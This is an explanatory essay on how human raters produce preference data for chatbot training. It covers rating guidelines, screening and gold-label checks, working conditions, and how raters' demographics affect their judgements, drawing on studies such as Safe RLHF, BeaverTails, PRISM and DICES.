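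Ranking helpfulness and safety separately avoids having to decide how much help is worth how much harm, but it can let other faults through. In one of the guidelines' examples, somebody asks what happened on January 6th and the answer describes a presidential election in Ukraine. That wouldn't help a user who wanted to know about the attack on the US Capitol, but the guidelines classify the answer as safe because the mistake doesn't concern safety, law or morality. Correctness doesn't count towards helpfulness either, so the error need not lower the answer's position in either ranking. Raters are even told to favour the more persuasive of two similarly helpful answers.

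In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this kind of labelling to train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer should do well with the reward model and badly with the cost model.

The chatbot's training then has to combine the two scores. In simplified form, it tries to maximise

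reward − λ × cost

where λ is a number that controls how heavily harm counts. If the chatbot's answers are too harmful on average, λ rises and the training pushes harder towards safety. If they are safer than required, λ falls and helpfulness matters more. The developers choose the limit that counts as too harmful.

The conflict between help and harm remains, but the developer now resolves it instead of the rater. Dai and colleagues argue that this keeps the conflict from biasing raters' judgements. It also makes the trade-off easier to see and adjust, because a developer can change the limit without paying for new ratings. The disadvantage is that the limit applies to an average over many answers, whereas a rater looking at the concert email can consider how much trouble that particular lie is likely to cause.

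Bai and colleagues had already collected helpfulness and harmfulness data separately, and their results show how much the raters' criterion matters. In one task, workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly to judge one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Differences between the requests in the two tasks may explain some of this. Models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data did well on both, so one model can learn when each quality matters if raters supply examples of both.

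### What happens when the instructions change

Ji and colleagues changed their procedure after two weeks. At first, each rater judged whether an answer was safe and ranked the answers in a single step. Raters and researchers disagreed so often about what made an answer harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. They disagreed in particular about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers then split the work into two stages and introduced the 14 categories. In their quality checks, agreement between raters and researchers rose by about 15%.

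The new instructions probably account for some of the improvement, but it is hard to say how much. The researchers changed the order of the work as well as the criteria, and by then the raters had two weeks of practice.

A cleaner experiment comes from outside chatbot training. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group judged the posts by their personal feelings. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

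When people judged tweets by their personal feelings, two of them agreed 73.9% of the time on average. Agreement was no better with just the short definition (72.5%), but rose to 93.7% with detailed guidelines. If the same is true of chatbot ratings, a sentence defining "helpful" may have very little effect on how raters choose, while several pages of rules and examples could have a large one. But comparing two long answers on several criteria is more complicated than deciding whether a tweet is hateful, so the effect might be smaller.

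Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate two ways of collecting labels. *Descriptive* annotation records what raters believe, as a survey would. *Prescriptive* annotation trains them to apply one belief written into the guidelines. The researchers think either can be useful, but that developers should choose one deliberately. Otherwise they can end up with data that represents neither a range of opinions nor one opinion applied consistently. Mercor's sample has this problem because it combines a question about what people prefer with instructions on how to decide.

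Chatbot ratings don't fit neatly into either category. When OpenAI asked raters to infer what a customer intended, it was asking about a third person's view rather than the raters' or its own. The customer knew the answer but wasn't there to give it. No such person exists for most hateful tweets, because no single reader's opinion decides whether a tweet is hateful.

Higher agreement among raters doesn't show that they understand users better. If a developer told raters always to choose the shorter answer, they would agree almost perfectly, and many users would get worse answers. The 15% improvement in *BeaverTails* means raters had come closer to the researchers' opinion. The guidelines require a neutral position on most political questions and treat strong opinions as unsafe. Raters can learn to apply this rule consistently, but someone practising for a debate who wants a one-sided case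 for legalising marijuana would be better off with an answer the rule marks down.

Even with separate criteria and detailed rules, raters didn't agree especially often. In the larger *BeaverTails* dataset, they agreed on 82% of safety labels, but only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time when making a single overall comparison. These results suggest that splitting the criteria isn't enough to make people agree, but they don't show that it made agreement worse, because the two projects used very different questions and answers.

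### Side effects of instructions

Instructions can influence raters in ways the developer never planned. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 tests of language understanding for which crowdworkers had written the questions. The workers' instructions usually included only a handful of examples, and on average 73% of a test's examples followed the same simple pattern of words. About 61% of the questions workers then wrote followed it too. For a test about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the resulting questions, although workers could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration of".

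This pattern could reflect the natural way to ask such questions. To check, the researchers collected new questions for two of the tests without showing workers any examples, and the usual patterns became much less common. Models trained only on questions that followed the patterns also tended to do worse on questions that didn't.

Raters who write requests or model answers, as many of InstructGPT's raters did, risk copying examples into a chatbot's training data. Mercor's sample tells people who write requests to avoid yes-or-no questions and anything too specific. A chatbot trained on the results would be trained on few questions like "Can I freeze hummus?" The research does not show whether raters who compare answers copy examples in a similar way.

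The best-known suspected side effect of guidelines for comparing answers is InstructGPT's habit of hedging, which Ouyang and colleagues thought might come from telling raters to reward humility. The published excerpt from their instructions contains no rule about humility, and even discourages one kind of hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the mistake and not say "It's not totally clear". However, the excerpt comes from the final evaluation, so it may differ from what raters read when they produced the training data.

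A developer could test this suspicion fairly easily by giving the rule about humility to a random half of its raters, training a reward model on each half's choices, and seeing which model scores hedging higher. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the effects of different instructions needed more study.

### Whose categories they are

Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing down the belief that raters must apply, because other people can then read it and object. This helps only if the guidelines are public and somebody is in a position to object. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang are less optimistic in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They spent several weeks at two companies where workers label images for computer vision systems, and found that the interests and priorities of people higher up shaped how workers interpreted the images. Workers had to apply categories that the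 researchers considered arbitrary. People at the companies mostly took this for granted and tended to see the choice of categories as a technical matter, while Miceli and colleagues see it as an exercise of power.

Raters who have to apply a client's definition of "helpful" are in a similar position to image labellers, though the work is different. They may be able to ask what a rule means but have little chance to change it. InstructGPT's researchers answered raters' questions and changed instructions that turned out to be confusing or inconsistent. All 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. Raters can understand a rule and still think it is bad for users, and the published results don't cover that.

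Somebody has to choose the rules, and letting each rater apply their own is not obviously fairer to users. A rater who disapproves of lying to employers could mark down the concert email for everyone. Written rules at least let people identify the decision and argue about it. For example, OpenAI published its reasons for putting helpfulness first in training, so readers can disagree with them.

### What the guidelines leave open

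In its instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, OpenAI acknowledged that trade-offs could be difficult and told raters to use their best judgement. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much judgement raters exercise. They compared raters to judges, who also have to apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. If the principles conflict, or if none favours either answer, the rater has to decide some other way.

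One study examined two public collections of human ratings, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and a dataset from the Peking University project. For each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", GPT-4o judged which of two answers the principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. No principle won every conflict, but Anthropic's raters most often sided with principles such as avoiding racism and sexism, and least often with being helpful or obedient, which fits a task about harm.

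Even when the principles agreed on the better answer, raters chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the Peking University data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests describing them as cases where somebody misread or ignored the text of the principles.

Both descriptions seem too harsh. The raters were never given the 21 principles, which came from a separate project, so they can't have misread them. The principles also count as agreeing when only one favours an answer and the other 20 favour neither, so some of these cases may have been nearly ties. GPT-4o could also have misjudged what a principle implied. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even one principle can require discretion, and that relying on GPT-4o may favour its point of view. When they tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went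 against the principles less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when the same model also judges what the principles imply.

Their argument about why rules can't remove discretion is more convincing than these percentages. If a developer adds principles, there will be fewer pairs of answers where no principle favors either one, but the principles will conflict more often. Narrowing the principles reduces these conflicts but leaves more pairs that none of them covers. The detailed hate speech guidelines that Röttger and colleagues used did remove most disagreement, but they covered a single question, while guidelines for a chatbot have to handle requests as varied as cover letters, medical worries and emails to Socrates.

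Judges usually have to give reasons, which other courts can review. A preference comparison normally records only which answer the rater preferred. Buyl and colleagues want datasets to include raters' reasons, and in Mercor's sample raters are already asked for them, including an explanation of any trade-offs. If two raters chose different answers to the concert request, their explanations might show that one was worried about the user's job and the other thought a day off was none of the chatbot's business.

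## How raters are chosen, checked and paid

Raters usually have to pass a test before they rate the concert request, and somebody may check their answers afterwards. Developers do this mainly to keep out careless people. It also affects which interpretations of a request get into the data, because a rater who regularly disagrees with the checker may fail the test, lose the work or learn to choose differently.

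### InstructGPT's screening test

OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers. They assessed candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because it was toxic, sexual or political. The researchers labelled the same text and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
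2. Candidates ranked several answers to customers' requests by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive requests that called for some tact. The researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that covered many groups between them, but could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

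The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tasks and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective.

A cutoff of 75% is fairly demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on rating summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Some of them might have missed the cutoff, though the screening questions may have been easier.

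An agreement score also doesn't show why a candidate disagreed with the researchers. Suppose one candidate is careful but interprets a fifth of requests differently from the researchers. They match the researchers 90% of the time when their interpretations agree and 10% of the time when they don't, which gives 74% overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Another candidate interprets everything as the researchers do, but gets bored and guesses on 40% of the comparisons, matching half of those by chance. That also gives 74% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). Rejecting the bored candidate improves the data, but rejecting the careful one might remove an interpretation that many users share.

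Once hired, raters could ask about hard cases in the researchers' shared chat room. A researcher's reply would tend to make the whole team agree, as a shared summary of a user's need would, even if the researcher had misread the request.

Some evidence suggests that screening made less difference than one might fear. The separate group of raters had not taken the screening test, yet they favoured InstructGPT about as often as the main team did. They also agreed with each other slightly more than the screened raters did, at 77% against 73%, so the test doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team. But two groups can prefer the same model overall while disagreeing about many individual requests.

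### Choosing people who write well

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers better. They invited experienced American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They read samples of these workers' conversations, looking mainly for sophistication and variety, and listed the people they wanted to keep working with. They also banned a few workers whose data was very poor.

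Under this system, raters could disagree with the researchers and keep their jobs. When Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 comparisons, raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The researchers suspected that this sample was unusually difficult, so it isn't clear that these raters would have failed OpenAI's test.

Despite the disagreement, the reward model learned much of what Anthropic wanted. It picked the intended answer in 86% of a separate set of comparisons designed to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This suggests that a developer can get useful data without requiring raters to agree with it. But selecting raters by their writing could introduce a different bias, because someone who enjoys long, sophisticated conversations with a chatbot may not be the best judge of what to give a user who types "fix this".

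### Gold labels

Developers can keep testing raters after hiring them by mixing in some comparisons for which they have already decided the correct answer, called the gold label. These comparisons are often called golden questions, and raters who get too many wrong may lose a bonus or stop getting work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study how well this works when raters respond to the incentive. A company can see a rater's choices but not how much effort went into them. In one version of their model, a rater considers a share θ of the comparisons properly and picks at random for the rest. If the golden questions have obvious answers, the rater gets each one right with probability

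θ + (1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ)/2

A rater who pays attention 80% of the time will get about 90% of answers right. The company pays every rater a basic wage and adds a bonus for those who do well enough.

Adding golden questions removes luck from the test much more slowly when raters can adjust their effort than when their effort is fixed. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. With only five golden questions, a sensible rater pays close attention, because two unlucky guesses would cost them the bonus. With a thousand, a rater who pays attention to slightly more than 60% of the work and guesses the rest can be fairly confident of passing. The company can raise the pass mark to get more effort, but raters will again end up close to it, where luck matters most. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n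 is the number of golden questions. Using four times as many questions therefore cuts the variance by only a little more than half.

Liu and colleagues treat laziness as the main problem in their model, but gold labels could also change the choices of raters who are working hard. A rater might think the weekend-work user needs support, but expect the checker to have chosen the ready-made message. If this is a golden question, choosing the message protects the rater's bonus. If it isn't, nobody will ask the user whether the rater was right. A rater who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to predict the checker's answer instead of judging what the user needs. Liu and colleagues did not test how often raters do this.

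Well-chosen golden questions should reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend using only questions with a clear answer, which would exclude the weekend-work request. Their example of an unclear question has two similar answers about the history of the bed, and a careful rater could reasonably choose either. They also recommend making golden questions look like all the others, so that raters can't save their effort for them. But then a rater can't be sure which requests are safe to interpret in an unusual way.

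To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to estimate how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other, then pick the pairs for which the estimate is furthest from 50%. In most of the six collections of preferences they tried, the model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But a reward model learns from earlier ratings, so these questions partly test whether new raters agree with old ones. If the earlier raters tended to miss how users felt, a more perceptive new rater could fail the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could check the questions before use.

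They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine comparisons. Two were golden questions, and people who got both right received a bonus worth half their basic pay. For 45 people, these two questions looked like the rest, while the other 45 saw an added line telling them which answer to pick.

When the golden questions were disguised, people who got both right scored 92% on the other seven, compared with 81% for everyone else. When the golden questions came with instructions, the scores were 90% and 83%. Disguised questions were therefore somewhat better at identifying careful raters, although the 11-point gap amounts to less than one of the seven questions. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

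In one golden question, a user who is bitter about a breakup asks how to make their ex feel bad on social media. One answer advises against it and suggests talking to friends or a therapist, and the other lists ways to do it. The first answer is clearly safer, but the second would have been just as clearly correct if the raters had been following the *BeaverTails* rule for helpfulness, which is to get the job done. A gold label can be certain because the developer chose a simple criterion, even if nobody knows what would help the user.

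### Checking raters against GPT-4

For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues at Stanford tested workers on 25 comparisons on which most of the five student authors had agreed, and hired the 16 whose choices most often matched the students'. During the project, they also compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others, so the researchers stopped working with this person and deleted their ratings.

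This was probably a sensible decision. Someone who picks between two answers at random will agree with anyone about half the time, but a careful person with unusual tastes could get the same score. Showing the worker some of the same pairs again would have helped to distinguish the two cases, since a person with stable tastes should repeat most of their choices.

The check is also slightly circular, because Dubois and colleagues wanted to find out how well language models could imitate human raters. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). Removing a rater for disagreeing with GPT-4 raises GPT-4's measured agreement with people. Removing one worker out of 16 should change that figure by only about a percentage point, but a developer that routinely removed raters for this reason could end up with people whose judgments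 add little to the model's own choices.

### Time, training and pay

Dubois and colleagues paid raters $0.25 per comparison, aiming for a wage of $15 an hour. At that rate, a rater has to compare one pair of answers a minute to earn the target wage, and one who takes two minutes on each pair to work out what the user meant earns $7.50 an hour.

Commercial raters often have time limits as well. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The respondents also included content moderators and writers. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for raters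 in general, but respondents worked for 28 companies, so some problems are not confined to one firm.

About 69% of respondents had jobs with an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally. A worker at the contracting firm Telus described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that could be three hours long. A former worker at Outlier, another rating platform, recalled getting five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A rater who has to skim a long conversation could easily miss the message where the weekend-work user mentioned having already complained.

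Only 14% of respondents found the standards they had to meet completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Some 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. The former Outlier worker, who has expertise in business, said a reviewer without this expertise had marked down their work, and that managers discouraged appeals because ratings were "a numbers game". Raters who don't know why they lose marks have even more reason to pick whatever they think a reviewer expects.

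About 36% of respondents called their training ineffective, and 46% said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organisations' summary says 87% received such tasks, but that figure appears to include everyone who didn't answer "never", including people who received them about once a month.

Raters may also have to judge subjects they don't understand. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that Google used to encourage raters of specialised AI answers to pass them on if they lacked the expertise. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand. This has some merit, because a layperson is often a good judge of whether another layperson could follow an explanation. But a rater who can judge the tone of a medical answer and not the dosage may give a dangerous answer a high rating because it is clear and kind.

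Raters made similar complaints to the Guardian, which published an investigation by Varsha Bansal into Google's contract raters in September 2025. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli (2025) welcomed the investigation as overdue. Ten raters told the newspaper that they were disillusioned with working in isolation to ever tighter deadlines, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, one had to work on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster, and imagined somebody in a car looking up their own diagnosis.

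Google replied that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a rushed rating wouldn't train Gemini directly, but it could still influence which version of a system Google keeps. Kirn Gill II, a search rater at Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google shows raters the results from two versions of its search algorithm side by side. Raters judge the results partly by how well they meet the user's needs.

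Some raters are happy with the work. In the anonymous survey of InstructGPT's raters, 18 of the 19 respondents found it enjoyable and engaging, 17 thought their pay was fair, and all 19 were glad they had done it, though six found it repetitive. This sample is also biased, because fewer than half of the roughly 40 raters replied and all of them had passed OpenAI's selection process. But the results suggest that a small team in close contact with researchers can have a much better experience than the one AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe.

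The median pay in the union's survey was $15 an hour, but Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that lawyers, bankers and other specialists can earn $150 an hour or more for training AI models. These specialists have little job security, so they too have a reason to keep reviewers happy.

### Raters who use AI or choose the worst answer

Some raters cope with the work by having a chatbot do it. In September 2026, Cox interviewed three contractors working on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. These individual accounts don't show what share of ratings came from AI.

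Other contractors are assigned to catch raters who use AI to do their work. Under an internal document, these reviewers may not use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of a rater's work instead. Signs include repetitive wording, frequent em dashes and finishing very quickly. Reviewers also must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, since that would help cheaters hide it. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard for an honest rater who is wrongly suspected to defend themselves.

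A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

They may be right if few people do this. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, A's share falls to 68%. If that tenth always choose B, it falls to 63%, which is worse but still a majority. This assumes that many people rate the same pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, so nobody could outvote a saboteur on the same pair, though other raters' choices on similar requests would still dilute the effect.

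Gold labels are quite good at catching raters who answer at random. Someone choosing randomly between two answers has a one in four chance of getting two gold-labelled questions right, but only about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten right. Gold labels are probably much worse at catching raters who use AI, because a chatbot should do well on questions with obvious answers, especially if another model picked them.

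## Whether raters' backgrounds change their ratings

Two raters may disagree about the weekend-work request because one grew up where people argue with their managers and the other grew up where that would be shocking. If such differences vary with nationality, age, race or politics, a developer's choice of raters partly determines what its chatbot learns.

### Who the raters are

The anonymous survey of InstructGPT's raters is one of the few public descriptions of a developer's rating team. About three-quarters of the 19 people who replied were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). With numbers this small, the whole team's makeup may have been quite different.

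OpenAI did not publish a matching survey of the customers whose requests these raters judged. About 96% of the requests were in English. A graduate in Manila may understand them and still disagree with a customer in Ohio about how bluntly someone can write to a manager.

More recent figures come mostly from research projects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes ratings that Meta gathered from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. By comparison, Anthropic's 2022 data came from 115 people. Little is public about the much larger workforces behind today's commercial chatbots, such as the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms, so outsiders can't say how closely these workers resemble chatbot users.

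### How the choice of people changes the winner

The most direct test of whether raters' backgrounds matter is PRISM, a collection of ratings that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The participants answered questions about themselves and then talked to chatbots, usually six times: twice about anything they liked, twice about something that mattered to them, and twice about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

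PRISM's participants wrote their own requests, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger meant. They also had no guidelines defining a good answer. Differences between their ratings should therefore reflect what they wanted from a chatbot, which makes PRISM useful for studying users as well as raters.

Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they asked about. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did. But people from different backgrounds asked many of the same things. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists. Participants disagreed about answers even when their questions were the same, so differences in subject matter don't fully explain the differences in ratings.

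The models' ranking also depended on where participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places in Asia, another rose seven places in Africa, and a third fell four places in the US. Some of this movement is probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the order of the top ten models changed a lot from one draw to the next.

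They then tested what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone:

1. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample of Americans that roughly matched the census. They also drew groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.
2. Each group's choice was the model with the highest average rating from its members.
3. The researchers measured how well that model suited the whole sample, and how well it suited people outside the restricted groups, such as women and non-binary people when only men had chosen.
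4. They repeated this for many random groups, and ran the same experiment with a British sample.

Smaller groups of raters were more likely to choose a model that other people disliked. In the American sample, all-male groups tended to choose worse models for the population than mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups chose better models than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white. This can happen because white people make up most of the sample, so a model that suits them can raise average satisfaction even if it suits others less.

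The most popular model was a participant's first choice 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. This is well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half, so no group could have found a model that most people preferred.

The experiment involved choosing between finished chatbots. Training a chatbot on the groups' ratings might produce larger or smaller differences. Still, the experiment shows that picking different raters can affect people who had no part in the choice.

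### Ratings of offence, politeness and safety

Most research on raters' backgrounds concerns simpler judgements than which chatbot answer is better. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 Americans who matched the US population by sex, age and race, and divided them among four tasks. In one, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

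In another task, closer to the weekend-work request, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, again from 1 to 5. College graduates scored the same emails about 0.15 points lower than people whose education had ended at high school. Raters in their early fifties scored them about 0.3 points higher than the youngest group did. An older rater may therefore find a message to the boss polite when a young graduate finds it a little curt.

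Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with an earlier set for the same Reddit comments. White raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the earlier scores, while Black and Asian raters' averages had correlations of about 0.4. The researchers suggest that white people probably produced most of the earlier ratings. Another possible explanation is that the white averages combined more ratings. Each comment had about nine new ratings, most of them presumably from white people, and an average of several ratings usually correlates better with other scores than one person's rating does.

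*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES, a collection Google researchers built for chatbot safety. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving. All 123 American raters judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. The researchers recruited raters from four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups, and later removed 19 whose work looked careless.

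Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some characteristics influence safety ratings more than others, but give few figures for the size of these effects. Ordinary raters differed much more clearly from Google's in-house safety experts. The majority rating differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations, usually because the expert considered the conversation unsafe and most raters did not.

Quality checks can also change the makeup of a rater pool. The DICES researchers removed 14 of the 61 men and only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been more careless, but a developer that recruits a balanced pool and then removes raters should check whether the pool is still balanced.

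### Why some group differences disappear

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings and found that every significant demographic effect disappeared. The original analysis had accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the raters were.

The 262 raters produced about 13,000 ratings, or roughly 50 each. If a few of the Black raters happened to be strict, each of them added about 50 high scores. Treating those scores as independent would overstate the evidence about Black raters in general. Maurer and colleagues accounted for personal strictness by giving each rater a separate starting level.

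The estimated differences barely changed, but they became much less certain. Black raters still scored comments about 0.19 points higher than Asian raters, as in the original analysis, but the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.16. The true difference could plausibly be anything from about −0.13 to 0.50 points, a range that includes no difference at all. Asking the same people to rate more comments wouldn't have helped much. Recruiting four times as many people would have roughly halved the uncertainty, enough to make a difference of this size statistically significant.

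Other results deserve similar caution. Pei and Jurgens analysed the politeness ratings the same way as the offensiveness ratings. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), American workers labelled social media posts about elections. Of the workers' characteristics, political ideology was most strongly associated with calling a post speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most other associations were much weaker. The test counted about 3,000 labelling assignments, but the same workers had done many of them.

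Maurer and colleagues also analysed three other collections of ratings of harmful language. Age, gender and race rarely had a clear effect on their own, but combinations of characteristics sometimes did. In one collection, older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ones than younger liberals. Comparing all older raters with all younger ones could miss both differences because they would partly cancel out. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports a similar pattern in chatbot safety ratings. Women reported fewer safety problems than men among Asian raters, but more among white and South Asian raters.

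Such combinations are plausible, but there are so many that some will appear by chance. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters in one collection into two groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another collection, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to texts containing slang and misspellings, but more of them had happened to receive texts of this kind that weren't hateful.

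### What a group reveals about one rater

A real difference between groups may still be of little use for predicting an individual's ratings. Assuming that each person resembles their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by training models to predict whether each of 5,002 people would call an online comment toxic. One version had a separate component for each person, which learned from that person's other ratings. A second added components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept the group components but shuffled people between the groups at random.

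All three versions did about equally well, and none of the differences in the experiment was statistically significant. For male raters, the score out of 100 was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a study of four other tasks that found no significant differences between men and women.

The researchers acknowledge a limitation of the prediction experiment. Each person had rated about 22 comments on average, so the model already had direct evidence of what most of them considered toxic. Learning that a strict rater is a woman may then not improve its predictions at all, even if gender would help predict the ratings of someone who had never rated anything.

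*Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes a similar test with large language models. Training them on people's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of those people's ratings, but training them on the people's own ratings helped considerably. A developer predicting whether a rater would prefer a firm or gentle message to the boss would probably learn more from a few of the rater's previous choices than from the rater's age.

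### How a small difference can decide a request

A developer still needs to consider who is in its rater pool, despite the evidence against using groups to predict individuals. Suppose 55% of raters under 35 prefer a firm message to the boss, compared with 45% of older raters. Guessing a person's choice from their age would be right 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

But the mix of ages in the pool can decide which answer wins. If three-quarters of the raters are under 35, the firm message wins with 52.5% of choices. If only a quarter are, the gentle one wins by the same margin. Over thousands of similar comparisons, these small majorities could lead the reward model to favor firm messages in one case and gentle ones in the other. The same ten-point difference between age groups changes the winner only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If 90% of younger raters and 80%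 of older raters preferred the firm message, it would win in either pool.

The standard errors in Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of the offensiveness ratings imply that individual raters' average scores typically vary by a little under 0.6 points, about twice the estimated difference between Black and white raters. If that difference is real, a randomly chosen Black rater would be stricter than a randomly chosen white rater about 64% of the time. A developer who guessed a person's strictness from their race would often be wrong, but replacing all the white raters with Black raters would still change the average rating.

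In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexist tweets, the tweets themselves accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, leaving 8% for raters' demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that an African rater would call a tweet sexist were only 6% of the odds for the comparison group. If the comparison group would call a tweet sexist half the time, African raters would do so about 6% of the time. If the comparison group would call it sexist 99.9% of the time, African raters would still do so about 98% of the time. An estimate this extreme may rest on only a few people, but it illustrates how a group difference can strongly affect ratings of borderline tweets while barely changing ratings of clear ones.

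Both examples concern averages over many raters. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, so which answer won depended heavily on who that rater was. The same rater might also have chosen differently another time.

### Differences within countries

To test how much nationality matters when choosing a varied pool of raters, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample from each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short answers to each. In most cases, the researchers selected three of the answers to express different values. One might appeal to religion or family tradition, another to reason and individual choice, and a third would fall between them. The fourth was the standard answer from Llama 3.3, one of Meta's models.

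Zhang and colleagues found large differences between people within each country and surprisingly small ones between countries. They think this may be because the requests were everyday ones, while international surveys of values ask directly about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. If they are right, a developer could get less variety than it expected from hiring people in five countries, or a lot of variety from hiring in one.

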